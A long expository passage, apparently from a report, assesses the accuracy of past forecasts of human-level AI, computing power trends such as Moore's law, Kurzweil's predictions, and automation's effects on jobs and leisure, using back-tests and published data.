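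Armstrong and Sotala had theoretical reasons to expect poor predictions. Experts do best at repetitive tasks where they soon learn whether they were right, but nobody predicting human-level AI had had that feedback. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished problems that steady work can solve from problems that need a new idea. Managers can estimate how long a video game will take to develop, but mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will settle a question like the Riemann hypothesis. If human-level AI needed new ideas, its arrival would be just as hard to predict.

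They reported four main results:

- Predictions often differed by fifty years.
- Predictions clustered 16 to 25 years ahead. That range held 21 of the 62 by experts (34 per cent) and 13 of the 33 by other people (39 per cent).
- The 15 predictions that had already failed had a similar distribution, so newer ones might contain the same errors.
- People did not tend to predict AI for the end of their own lives. Only 12 of 55 predictions (22 per cent) fell within five years of the forecaster's life expectancy.

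The comparison between experts and non-experts was based on an error. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* points out that the public spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" instead of a model or an argument. Several people, including Good, Moravec and Kurzweil, therefore appeared in both groups, and the journalist Darrach counted as an expert. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), Sotala confirmed the error and said it had been found only because the data were public.

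AI Impacts had already sorted the forecasters roughly by field. It treated researchers who aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines with broad, humanlike abilities, as a separate group from other AI researchers. Armstrong then worked out how far ahead each group's predictions fell:

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
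| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

These groups look different, but they are small. The percentages are consistent with groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8 people, so the gap between the two kinds of researcher could be due to chance (p of about 0.16). Even a real gap would not show which kind knew more, because people who think human-level AI is close have more reason to work on it.

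AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes further corrections, which cut the 95 predictions to 65. The original set contained duplicates, repeated forecasts by the same person and some statements that were not about general AI. It also counted each survey as a single prediction, so Michie's poll of 67 people was given the same weight as one person's forecast, though it seems to appear in the set twice, once under Firschein's name.

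The evidence supports only a weak form of the claim that AI is always about twenty years away. If everyone had been aiming at the same year, later forecasters should have put it fewer years ahead. In the corrected data, the number of years ahead hardly changed with the date of the prediction (a correlation of 0.13), and Good's estimates similarly kept moving. But most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, which leaves little time for such a difference to appear, and Michie's respondents don't fit the pattern at all.

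The resemblance to failed predictions is weaker still. A prediction made in 1970 could have failed by 2012 only if it looked less than 42 years ahead, so the failed predictions were bound to be fairly short-range. The result about lifespans has held up better, since AI Impacts found almost no correlation (−0.017) between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait.

Armstrong, Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh followed up with case studies of five famous predictions, which MIRI's *New Paper* (2014) summarises. The cases include the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name and promised significant progress in one summer, and a critique of AI by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. The three researchers concluded that experts were generally overconfident and that explicit models did better than unaided judgement. The five cases, chosen for their fame, illustrate these conclusions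 but are too few to establish them.

### Was the hype typical?

Muehlhauser accepts that some founders of AI were far too optimistic between 1956 and 1973, but he argues that the hype was less widespread and less extreme than its reputation suggests. Most early publications in the field contain no prediction of when human-level AI would arrive, and the people who did offer dates may have been the most optimistic.

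He also found many cautious predictions. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider cited an Air Force study that expected machines to do little militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980, and he added that the period in which people and computers worked as partners might last 10 years or 500. In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote that the problem of machines smarter than people was "a long way in the future" and might never arise. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky offered to bet that a computer of the day could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce of Bell Labs asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it.

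The later record suggests that the field learned from its failures. The MIRI collection contains only three individual forecasts of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by David Waltz. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow tasks such as configuring computer orders. AI researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" in 1984 to warn colleagues what would happen if they promised too much again.

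Michie's poll supports Muehlhauser, since nearly three-quarters of the respondents expected a wait of more than twenty years. It also has about six times as many participants as the MIRI collection has other forecasts from before 1980. But by 1972 researchers had seen the early promises fail, so the poll is weak evidence of what researchers thought ten years earlier.

RAND's automation panel was better timed. Its median date for the IQ test, 1990, was about as optimistic as Minsky's "generation", but many of its members doubted that computers would ever become the most significant intelligence on earth. This suggests that the founders' optimism about particular feats was fairly common but their confidence in general intelligence was not. However, the panelists came from a mixture of professions, and no known survey asked AI researchers for a date at the height of the hype.

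The median prediction in the corrected MIRI data put AI 30 years ahead, and the six earliest predictions all put it closer than that. If each had been equally likely to fall above or below the median, the chance of all six falling below it would be 1 in 64. But these predictions were public statements, and AI Impacts found that dates predicted in public statements are roughly ten years earlier than those given by similar people in surveys. Some of the early optimism therefore probably reflects who chose to make public predictions.

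Muehlhauser also asked whether an outsider could have known better at the time. He guesses that after less than 15 hours of study, mostly spent talking to Simon and Minsky, he might have believed them. After more than 40 hours, he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce, especially if he had read Dreyfus's 1965 report for RAND, whose criticisms of the programs of the day he considers largely correct. Shannon had suggested in 1961 that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a new kind of computer, in which no single component has a simple job. The neural networks that now do both tasks fit that description well. But Muehlhauser admits that he read these critics knowing what had happened over the next fifty years.

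## Trend curves: what they predicted and what was read into them

Simon and Minsky gave little explanation of how they had arrived at their dates. Moravec calculated his from the growth of computing power, a measured trend that other people could check. The strongest case for forecasting by calculation rests on measured trends, and forecasts based on them had the highest hit rate in Mullins's sample. But the computing power curve predicted only computing power, so forecasters who used it to predict when a robot or a translating telephone would arrive had to add assumptions that nobody had measured.

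### From past figures to a forecast

Many technologies improve by a roughly constant percentage each year. On an ordinary graph, such growth is a curve that gets steeper and steeper. Taking logarithms turns it into a straight line, which is easy to fit and extend:

ln(quantity) = a + b × year

The slope b is the growth rate, and the quantity doubles every ln 2 ÷ b years. The forecaster fits a and b to the past figures, extends the line to the target year and converts the result back into ordinary units.

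A useful forecast also has a margin of error. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, start from the latest figure and add the average yearly change for each year ahead. They treat any departure from that average as a shock that shifts all later values too, so errors build up:

expected squared error = K² × (h + h² ÷ m)

Here h is the number of years ahead, m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the slope, and K is the typical size of one year's shock, measured in logarithms. The first term, h, comes from future shocks, and the second, h² ÷ m, comes from error in the estimated slope. More past data reduces only the second term.

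Gordon Moore's forecast shows how much a trend line's slope matters. In 1965 Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, drew a line through five points for the years 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. Each point was the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component, and along the line that number doubled every year. The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* puts the 1965 figure at 50 to 60 components. If we start from 64 for simplicity, ten doublings give 65,536, which matches the 65,000 that Moore's *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* forecast for 1975. Ten more doublings would give 67 million for 1985.

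The table shows what happens to these two forecasts if the true doubling time is longer than a year.

| True doubling time | Components after 10 years | Forecast too high by a factor of | Components after 20 years | Forecast too high by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 65,536 | 1 | 67 million | 1 |
| 13 months | 38,000 | 1.7 | 23 million | 2.9 |
| 15 months | 16,384 | 4 | 4.2 million | 16 |
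| 18 months | 6,500 | 10 | 660,000 | 100 |
| 24 months | 2,048 | 32 | 65,536 | 1,024 |

If a forecast assumes that the number of components on a chip doubles every 12 months, but it actually doubles every 13, the forecast for 20 years ahead will be nearly three times too high. Errors in the doubling time look much smaller when measured as a delay. With a doubling time of 15 months, chips would reach 67 million components after 25 years instead of 20. The forecast would be 16 times too high for the year it named, but Mullins's 30 per cent rule would still count it as a hit, because the rule allows a 20-year forecast to be off by six years either way.

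### How the computing curves did

In 1975 Moore, by then at Intel, checked his forecast in a conference speech. He said the complexity of integrated circuits had "approximately doubled every year since their introduction" (quoted by WikiChip). His data point for 1975 in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) was a memory chip that stored 16,384 bits, which has about 65,000 components if each bit takes four.

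By that measure the forecast was almost exactly right, but memory chips were the densest kind. Microprocessors of the mid-1970s had around 5,000 transistors, so the forecast was more than ten times too high for them.

Moore then revised his forecast. According to The Chip Letter, he expected the number of components to be doubling every two years by about 1980. If this means five more years of annual doubling and then five at the slower rate, it gives about 12 million components in 1985. Million-bit memory chips came on the market at about that time with roughly two million components, so the revised forecast was about six times too high. Doubling every two years from 1975 onwards, which is the version of Moore's law that people remember, would have given a more accurate 2.1 million.

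That version also lasted, and Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* finds that the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years for more than half a century. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971. Doubling that every two years gives 77 billion after 50 years, and Apple's largest chip of 2021 had 57 billion. Few forecasts have come so close over fifty years, though nobody made this one in 1971. Mollick (2006) points out that Moore changed the slope after ten years, despite the law's reputation as "the only stable ruler" for companies. Moore had not expected much precision. According to The Chip Letter, he later said he was "just trying to get across the idea" that the technology had a future.

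Moravec's projections of computing power also did well. In *Mind Children* he estimated that a humanlike machine would need about 10 trillion operations per second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. In 2003 Virginia Tech built a supercomputer that passed it for about $5 million, and in 2020 Microsoft began selling a $500 games console that peaks at 12 trillion operations per second. The console reaches that peak only on work that its graphics chip can do in parallel. A strict grader might therefore wait for a faster general-purpose processor before counting the second prediction as met, but the hardware has kept up with his projections either way.

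He expected lizard-like robots by 2010 and estimated that they would need a few billion instructions per second. Good desktop processors did tens of billions by then, but nobody was selling such a robot.

The political scientist William Ascher had already described this weakness in *Forecasting* (1978), a review of American forecasts of population, the economy, energy, transport and technology, including computer performance. He concluded that a forecast's core assumptions affected its accuracy much more than its method did. He warned of "assumption drag", the habit of keeping an assumption after new data have contradicted it. The 1935 population projection that Revelle recalled failed this way, because people kept quoting it after birth rates had risen. Moore avoided the problem in 1975 by changing his slope.

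### Testing the rule on the past

People may remember the famous curves because those trends continued, so a handful of them cannot show how well extrapolation works in general. Hindcasting can provide better evidence. Researchers pick a past year, apply a fixed forecasting rule to only the data up to that year, and compare the result with what happened. They repeat this for every possible year and for many technologies.

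Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, used this method to compare six rules on 62 technologies, with between 10 and 39 years of data for each. The main rivals were:

- Moore's law in a general form, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year
- Wright's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each time total production to date doubles
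- Goddard's law, in which cost depends on the amount produced that year, as it would if only economies of scale mattered

The other three combined these rules or added a delay. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's close behind. Goddard's did worse in short-range forecasts. A rule that combined Moore's and Wright's fitted the past well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison. It had enough adjustable parameters to fit chance variation in the old data.

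Wright's and Moore's laws performed alike because production usually grew exponentially too. If a factory's total output doubles every three years, a cost that falls with each doubling also falls every three years. The test slightly favoured Wright's law by using actual production figures, which a real forecaster would have to predict. A later back-test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), again found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and found that the two laws usually erred in the same direction by similar amounts.

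Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between forecasting rules. Computer hardware improved unusually fast, but Nagy and colleagues found that it followed the same kind of curve as other products, including beer.

Farmer and Lafond used 53 technologies to test how quickly forecast errors grow. They estimated each slope from only five yearly changes, which let them make 6,391 forecasts for up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size. Good and bad years tended to come in runs, and the predicted errors matched the actual ones once they allowed for this. Beyond 11 years, progress tended to be a little slower than forecast. Longer histories gave better forecasts, up to 16 yearly changes, the most they could test properly.

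The table shows how forecast error grows for transistors, using the simple formula without the allowance for runs. Their price fell by about 0.50 a year in logarithms, so it halved every 17 months, and K was 0.24.

| Years ahead | Typical error with 5 past changes | Typical error with 16 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A factor of 1.3 | A factor of 1.3 |
| 5 | A factor of 2.1 | A factor of 1.8 |
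| 10 | A factor of 3.7 | A factor of 2.6 |
| 20 | A factor of 11 | A factor of 5 |

Allowing for runs of good and bad years raises the largest of these factors from 11 to about 23. Even 23 is small compared with the expected change, because at this rate a transistor becomes 22,000 times cheaper over 20 years. A forecaster with six years of data could have been confident that transistors would become far cheaper, but could not have predicted the price with confidence.

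A back-test gives the size of the error at every horizon, so a planner can work out how much to allow for it. Hit rates can't do this, because they count each forecast only as a hit or a miss. A back-test also shows why equally good methods can earn different hit rates. When a 20-year forecast of transistor prices is based on five past changes, its typical error is a factor of 11. That equals about five years of progress, which is within Mullins's six-year margin. Memory chips improved almost as fast but less steadily, and their typical error equals more than eight years of progress. The same rule would usually score a hit on transistors and often a miss on memory.

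Back-tests, which check a trend curve against data not used to fit it, are still uncommon. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, read 327 studies in full and found only 25 that met their requirements, one of which was a back-test. Back-tests also do not apply to the predictions most readers care about, because an invention that does not exist yet has no price history.

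### Kurzweil's figures for computing power

Kurzweil has relied on trend curves more than any other popular forecaster. His "law of accelerating returns" is the claim that information technologies improve exponentially and that the rate of improvement itself increases. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), he describes Moore's law as the fifth in a series of technologies that have sustained the growth of computing since the US census of 1890. He argues that when one technology reaches its limits, researchers come under pressure to find the next.

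In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Ray Kurzweil predicted that a $1,000 computer would perform a trillion calculations per second in 2009. He was right, at least about peak speed, since a graphics card that cost about $300 in 2008 could exceed that. He also predicted that in 2019 a computer costing $4,000 in 1999 money would perform 20 million billion calculations per second, which he took to be the capacity of a human brain.

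The second figure was far too high. Future and Cosmos' *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) compares it with an Apple desktop that could do 11 trillion calculations per second and puts the shortfall at about a thousandfold, though the ratio is closer to 1,800. However, an Apple desktop was poor value for raw speed. For about $6,000, equivalent to $4,000 in 1999, a buyer in 2019 could have built a machine with four fast graphics cards and a peak speed of about 54 trillion calculations per second. That is still 370 times too slow, or about 45 times if we count the less precise arithmetic that neural networks can use.

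Kurzweil's two figures imply that computing power per dollar would grow 5,000-fold in ten years, doubling about every ten months. Doubling every two years would have given a 32-fold increase. His error therefore came mostly from assuming that growth would speed up. Luu traces this assumption to Kurzweil's curve for transistors, which he fitted to data that included one very old point from before silicon chips. That point made the fitted curve rise ever more steeply.

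Some evidence supports Kurzweil's claim of long-run acceleration. Farmer and Lafond cite two studies that found faster-than-exponential improvement in computers over long periods, and suggest that a constant rate may hold only for 50 years or less. But acceleration over a century is weak evidence of acceleration in the next decade. Luu recalls that lecturers were already telling undergraduates around 2000 to expect trouble with computer performance.

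### From 86 per cent to 7 per cent

Kurzweil's predictions about devices and their uses have caused more argument than his figures. The often-quoted score of 86 per cent is his own. In 2010 he counted 147 predictions for 2009 in the 1999 book and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with him, later repeated the figure. Earlier in 2010 Kurzweil had counted 108 predictions in the same book and claimed that 102 of them, or 94 per cent, were right, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*.

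Luu's 7 per cent comes from a different list, the one on Wikipedia that Diamandis had cited, which covers several books and target dates from 1985 to 2019. Luu found 4 of 59 scorable predictions correct. He left out the figures for computing power because he considers peak speed meaningless as a measure. The two scores therefore cover different predictions, so comparing them doesn't show how much strictness alone changes a grade.

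Volunteers recruited by Stuart Armstrong provide a fairer comparison, because they and Kurzweil graded predictions for 2009 from the same book. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) divides those predictions into 172 statements. Of the verdicts from nine volunteers, 42 per cent were true or weakly true and 46 per cent were false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through a website for volunteers, was harsher, with 30 per cent true and 57 per cent false.

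| Grader | Predictions | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 2%, with 12% partly correct |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Second volunteer group | 172 for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Luu | 59 for 1985 to 2019 | 7% | 93% |

Most of the gap between Kurzweil's score and the volunteers' must come from how he interpreted his own predictions, not from his leniency about dates. He argues that he made predictions for decades rather than single years, so he counts a prediction as essentially correct if the event was only a few years away. But only 12 predictions depended on this, and without them he would still claim a score of 78 per cent.

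Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He marked this correct because people carried phones in their shirt pockets and clipped music players to their sleeves. On the same reading, which counts cameras and music players as computers, the prediction that most portable computers would lack keyboards is also true. IEEE Spectrum objects that such readings leave little to predict. In 2005 Kurzweil said that computers would "disappear" by 2010. If he meant only that phones and other small devices would do their work, he was describing devices people already owned.

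He also sometimes read his predictions very literally. He had predicted displays that project images onto the eye, and he defended this by pointing out that he had not said they would be common. But he had said that three-dimensional chips would be common, and he marked that correct too, although a 2008 market survey projected that they would make up only about 6 per cent of the non-memory market by 2015.

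The volunteers' verdicts also have problems. Only one person graded all 172 statements for 2009, so a few people had a large influence. The score also depended on how the text was divided into statements. One volunteer marked as false the prediction that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel. The same volunteer marked the next clause as true, but it predicted that local roads would still be mostly conventional, which hardly anyone in 1999 would have disputed.

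The predictions for 2019 did much worse. Karnofsky reports that volunteers rated 52 per cent of them flatly false, and that false or weakly false verdicts outnumbered true or weakly true ones by almost three to one. Luu objects to adding up the verdicts, because volunteers could skip predictions. He averages the verdicts on each prediction instead, which makes only 3 of the 105 "true". But 24 of the 34 volunteers graded the whole list, so skipping can't have changed the totals much. Averaging also pushes most predictions towards the middle of the scale, and Luu's method rates only 32 of the 105 "false", so his 3 per cent is no better as a hit rate than the totals he criticises.

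Nobody knows how many of the predictions on these lists would have come true by chance. Armstrong wrote that even 30 per cent correct was much better than chance, but when a reader asked how he knew, he called it a subjective impression. Luu argues that the correct predictions were mostly safe ones, such as that the world economy would not collapse. A reader of Armstrong's results thought that Kurzweil's software predictions had done much better than those about hardware and biology, and that few people in 1999 would have believed neural networks would be in wide use by 2019. Luu marks that prediction false because Kurzweil had written "neural nets and genetic algorithms", and genetic algorithms did not come into wide use.

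### What each device needed besides faster chips

Kurzweil treats his devices as consequences of the curve, but each also depended on conditions that the curve does not cover.

| Prediction | What else had to happen | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2009: people create most text by speaking | Accurate recognition software, and a preference for talking over typing, even in a shared office | The software became accurate in the 2010s, but people still type |
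| 2009: driverless cars on intelligent highways | Software that copes with unusual traffic, governments that pay for new roads, and laws that allow it | Driverless taxis arrived in 2020, on ordinary roads |
| 2009: people commonly use translating telephones | Good translation software | The first phone apps appeared that year, but worked poorly |
| 2019: nanotube lattices replace silicon chips | A way to manufacture them cheaply in huge numbers | Silicon remains standard |
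| 2019: paper books are almost obsolete | Readers who prefer screens | Printed books still outsell electronic ones |

If a device needs five things to happen by a certain date, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance, the chance of all five happening is only 33 per cent. A forecaster who is right about computing power and reasonably good at judging everything else will still be wrong about most such devices.

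Kurzweil's economic forecast was even further off. He expected that by 2009 accelerating returns from computers would have kept the economy growing, a forecast The New Atlantis highlights from a critical review in Forbes. Computers had become much faster, but in 2009 the United States was in its deepest recession since the 1930s, after a collapse in housing and banking.

A predicted event can also happen for reasons unrelated to the trend curve. Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 most teaching would take place through computers, often at a distance. This didn't happen until 2020, and then only for a time, because a pandemic had closed the schools. The technology had been good enough for years, but most people had preferred a classroom.

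Moore was more careful about this step. His 1965 article mentions home computers, automatic controls for cars and portable communications equipment, all of which came about, but he gave a date only for the number of components.

### How curves fail

Physical limits can stop a trend with little warning in the data. In 1965 Moore noted that smaller components could run faster on the same power per unit of area (quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore's Law*). In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out that if engineers shrank transistors and lowered their voltage in proportion, a chip could hold more and faster transistors without giving off more heat. Shrinking transistors this way stopped working in about 2005, because at very low voltages too much current leaks through a transistor that is switched off.

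Clock speed, the number of basic steps a processor takes per second, shows how this affected extrapolations. Intel's fastest desktop processors went from 100 megahertz in 1994 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, a 38-fold increase. The same growth over the next decade would have brought them to 144 gigahertz by 2014, 33 times the actual figure of about 4.4. Transistors kept getting smaller, and manufacturers used the extra ones to put several processors on each chip, but this helps only with work that a program can divide up. Someone who knew why clock speeds had been rising could have seen that the trend might end, which was not visible from the graph alone.

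**Changing the measure** can make a broken trend look intact. Moore's 1965 forecast was about the number of components on a chip at which each component cost the least. Intel's *Press Kit* now describes Moore's law as a doubling of transistors every two years "with minimal rise in cost", and popular accounts often describe it as a doubling of computer speed every 18 months. A forecaster who can choose among these measures after the event will usually find one that fits.

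Forecasts of speed are especially sensitive to the choice of measure. The Apple computer that Future and Cosmos used to check Kurzweil does about 3 billion operations per second by clock speed and 11 trillion by peak arithmetic. Kurzweil's figure for 2019 was too high by a factor of about six million on the first measure and 1,800 on the second. Even a series compiled in good faith can stop measuring the same thing, because the product changes. Farmer and Lafond give the example of television sets, which improved so much that prices per set are no longer comparable over time.

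**Choosing the curve after the fact** is the hardest fault to detect. Kurzweil's series of five technologies fits the past century closely, but he assembled it knowing which technologies had succeeded. If progress in silicon chips slows, he can add whatever replaces them as the sixth, and if nothing replaces them for twenty years, he can call it a pause between two technologies. His work on lifespans shows how much freedom a forecaster has in choosing a curve, even with good data. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year. Luu puts the actual annual gain at 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and finds that the historical graph was close to a straight line.

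The back-tests have this problem too. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because their costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount over the whole period. One of the 13 was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. For several decades experts had forecast its cost at about a third of the real figure, and a forecaster in 1970 could not have known that it would later be excluded.

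## Automation, jobs and the home: from working machine to social effect

A trend curve can show that computers will become cheaper, but not what employers and households will do with them. Many of the period's best-known predictions were about those effects. Forecasters expected automation to abolish jobs, shorten the working week, rid offices of paper and put robots in homes. Such a prediction usually contains four claims:

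1. The machine will work.
2. Its intended buyers will be able to afford it.
3. They will use it widely.
4. Its use will change work or life in the way the forecaster describes.

A forecaster can be right about the machine and its spread but wrong about its effect, as happened with computers and clerks.

### Why computers did not replace clerks

When firms first put computers in their offices, forecasters often predicted that millions of clerical jobs would disappear. The machines worked, became affordable and spread, but the number of American clerical workers rose from about 10 million in 1960 to more than 18 million in 1980, according to Riche (1982). Their share of all employment rose from about 15 to 19 per cent.

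The forecasters considered how much work a computer could take over, but not how much the amount of work would grow. If a computer halves the clerical time needed for each transaction and the number of transactions triples, the firm needs 1.5 times as many clerks. Machines can also make the remaining human tasks more valuable. Autor (2015) argues in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs* that people overlook this effect when they focus only on the jobs lost.

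The "cashless society" is a similar case. Carey and Kasunic (1982) found that the US government's job projections for 1980 had badly underestimated demand for cashiers and bank tellers, whom electronic payment was supposed to replace.

Clerical work did eventually shrink. By 2023 office support jobs made up about 12 per cent of American employment, though the official categories had changed. The prediction of fewer clerks would have looked wrong in 1980 but might now be considered decades early.

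### The Triple Revolution

In March 1964 the 32-member Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum about weapons, human rights and "cybernation", its word for the combination of computers and self-regulating machines. According to a magazine article of the time, reproduced in CESJ's *Own The Machine* (2012), the committee argued that machines would do so much of the productive work that human labour would earn less and less, and that the system of work and wages was "no longer viable". It therefore wanted the government to guarantee everyone "an adequate income as a matter of right". Modern Age's *To get the whole world out of bed* quotes this passage critically.

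The signers expected unemployment to keep rising but gave no figures. The unemployment rate was 5.2 per cent in 1964, 3.5 per cent in 1969 and 4.0 per cent in 2000, and the number of Americans with jobs roughly doubled between 1964 and 2000. Unemployment was much higher in some of the years between, but it rose in recessions and fell afterwards instead of climbing steadily.

The prediction about pay was slightly more accurate. *The Elusive Leisure Society* (Veal, 2009) cites research showing that real wages and salaries were static from 1973 to 1990, although output per hour kept growing. But most households still lived on wages, and automation is only one of several possible reasons why pay stopped rising.

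### The automation commission's arithmetic

Congress responded to the same fears by creating a commission in August 1964, when unemployment was about 5.0 per cent. Unemployment had fallen to 3.8 per cent by the time the commission reported in February 1966 (Conversable Economist, 2014). The New York Review of Books said the commission's job was "to exorcise the specter of technological unemployment". Its members included Daniel Bell, the economist Robert Solow, the union leader Walter Reuther and Thomas Watson of IBM.

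In *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress first checked whether productivity growth had jumped. Output per hour in the private economy had grown by 2 per cent a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War and by 3.2 per cent a year since 1947. Outside agriculture, growth had risen only from 2 to 2.5 per cent a year. The commission concluded that progress had accelerated but that no sharp break had occurred or was likely within ten years.

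They then worked out how fast the economy had to grow to keep unemployment steady:

required growth in output = growth in output per hour + growth in the labour force − yearly fall in hours per worker

The members expected output per hour to grow by about 2.8 per cent a year across the whole economy over the next decade, and the labour force by 1.9 per cent. Working hours had been falling by 0.3 to 0.4 per cent a year. The economy therefore had to grow by more than 4 per cent a year to keep unemployment from rising. The members wrote that if it grew more slowly, the resulting unemployment would be the fault of public policy, not technology.

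The economy grew by about 3 per cent a year from 1965 to 1975, and unemployment reached 8.5 per cent in 1975, during a recession that followed a sharp rise in oil prices. These figures fit the formula, but almost any outcome would, because the formula is mostly an accounting identity. The substantive forecast was that productivity would not leap, and it was correct, as productivity growth slowed in the 1970s.

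The commission also published employment projections for 1975 by the government's Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). The table compares two of these projections with a straight line drawn through the figures for 1947 and 1964.

| Share of employment | 1964 | Projection for 1975 | Straight line | Actual, 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-collar workers | 44.2% | 48.3% | 50.2% | 49.8% |
| Blue-collar workers | 36.3% | 33.7% | 33.3% | 33.0% |

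The projections were good, but the straight line was slightly better on both. The statisticians also did well on total employment, projecting 88.7 million people in work for 1975. The official count was 85.8 million, which no longer included 14- and 15-year-olds. They did less well on manufacturing, projecting 19.7 million jobs when the actual number was 18.3 million.

The projected total was accurate partly by luck. The projection assumed 3 per cent unemployment, so the high rate in 1975 should have left employment well below the projected level. But the labour force also grew faster than expected, partly because more women took jobs, and the two errors largely cancelled out.

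### Shorter hours and the age of leisure

Other forecasters expected automation to bring leisure instead of unemployment. Dennis Gabor, one of RAND's panellists, wrote in 1964 that the "Age of Leisure" would arrive in Western countries within a generation. Kahn and Wiener gave figures, which Veal collects from *The Year 2000*. They put the working year of an American with a more or less full-time job at 2,000 hours and offered several possibilities for the year 2000:

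- 1,700 to 1,900 hours, if post-war trends continued
- well below 1,500 hours, possibly even below 1,000, if people again took more of their productivity gains as leisure, which they thought probable
- 1,600 hours in one scenario
- 1,100 hours in a "leisure-oriented" scenario, with 147 working days and 218 days off

Whether the extrapolated trend was right depends on whose hours we count. Fortune's *The leisure revolution that never came* (2014) gives an average of about 1,800 hours a year in 1972 and 1,700 in 2011, which suggests a figure between the two for 2000. The trend was right on that measure. But Kahn and Wiener were describing full-time workers, and an average for all workers can fall just because more people work part-time.

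*Shortage of Leisure* reports that full-time hours rose slightly from 1970 to 2000, staying between about 42 and 44 a week. Working 43 hours a week for 47 weeks comes to about 2,000 hours a year. The Economic Policy Institute (1992) found that fully employed Americans worked 138 hours more in 1989 than in 1969. All the forecasts were too low on this measure, but the extrapolated trend was the closest.

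Veal suggests that slow productivity growth may explain the failure. Kahn and Wiener seem to have assumed growth of 3 per cent a year, but it fell below 2 per cent after 1970, so output per hour rose by only about 85 per cent by the end of the century. That was still enough for the leisure scenario, because someone whose hourly pay had risen by 85 per cent could have earned a 1965 income in about 1,080 hours a year. Many workers' pay rose much less, and those who did gain mostly chose, or had to accept, more income instead of more free time.

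Kahn and Wiener noticed that Americans had taken very little of their post-war gains as leisure, but they expected this to change and, according to Veal, gave no reason. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith, looking at the same record in 1967, did not expect an age of leisure, because industrial workers' real weekly earnings had nearly doubled in about thirty years while their working week had hardly changed. In 1970 the journalist Gilbert Burck was also doubtful, because he expected the time saved in making goods to go into providing services, where productivity is harder to raise.

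### A model of office automation

In the 1980s, fears about office jobs returned with the microprocessor. In 1983 the Nobel-winning economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with the horses that tractors had replaced on farms (quoted in Autor and Salomons, *Robocalypse Now*). In *The Future Impact of Automation on Workers* (1986), he and Faye Duchin tried to calculate the effect on jobs.

They used an input-output model, which records how much each industry buys from every other industry and how many workers of each occupation it needs per unit of output. The forecaster changes these numbers to represent new technology, and the model calculates how many workers a given level of national output would require. An advantage of this method is that it includes the extra jobs in making the computers.

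The best-known result was that intensive automation would allow the economy of 2000 to produce the same output with over 20 million fewer workers (about 12 per cent) than with older technology. This compared two hypothetical economies, so employment statistics cannot confirm or refute it. According to the publisher's summary, Leontief and Duchin expected no dramatic unemployment by 2000, as long as the economy managed the transition.

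Their projections for particular occupations can be scored. Hunt and Hunt (1986), in *Clerical Employment and Technological Change*, published the projections for 1982 to 1995, which Duchin had supplied. The data on actual changes in clerical jobs start in 1983, when the official categories changed.

| Group | Projected change, 1982–95 | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| All employment | +34% | About +25% |
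| All clerical workers | −1% | Up by more than 10% |
| Secretaries | −7% | About −14% |
| Cashiers | +39% | About +36% |

The model did well on cashiers and correctly projected a decline in secretaries. It did not project the growth of other clerical work, such as handling insurance claims and collecting bills, most of which it grouped into one large category.

Hunt and Hunt had identified the main weakness before the results were known. Leontief and Duchin assumed that word processors would save 80 per cent of a typist's time, a figure in line with the most optimistic of several sources, a magazine article. Another source put the saving at 20 per cent. They also assumed that 70 per cent of typists would have the machines by 1990 and that easier editing would create no extra work. The labour needed for a given amount of typing would then fall by:

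0.7 × 0.8 = 56 per cent

With the lower estimate, it would fall by only 14 per cent. The choice of source therefore mattered more than anything the model calculated.

Leontief and Duchin also left out all productivity growth that did not come from computers, so their model projected 46 per cent more jobs for farmers, although farm employment had been falling for decades.

### Which approach came closest

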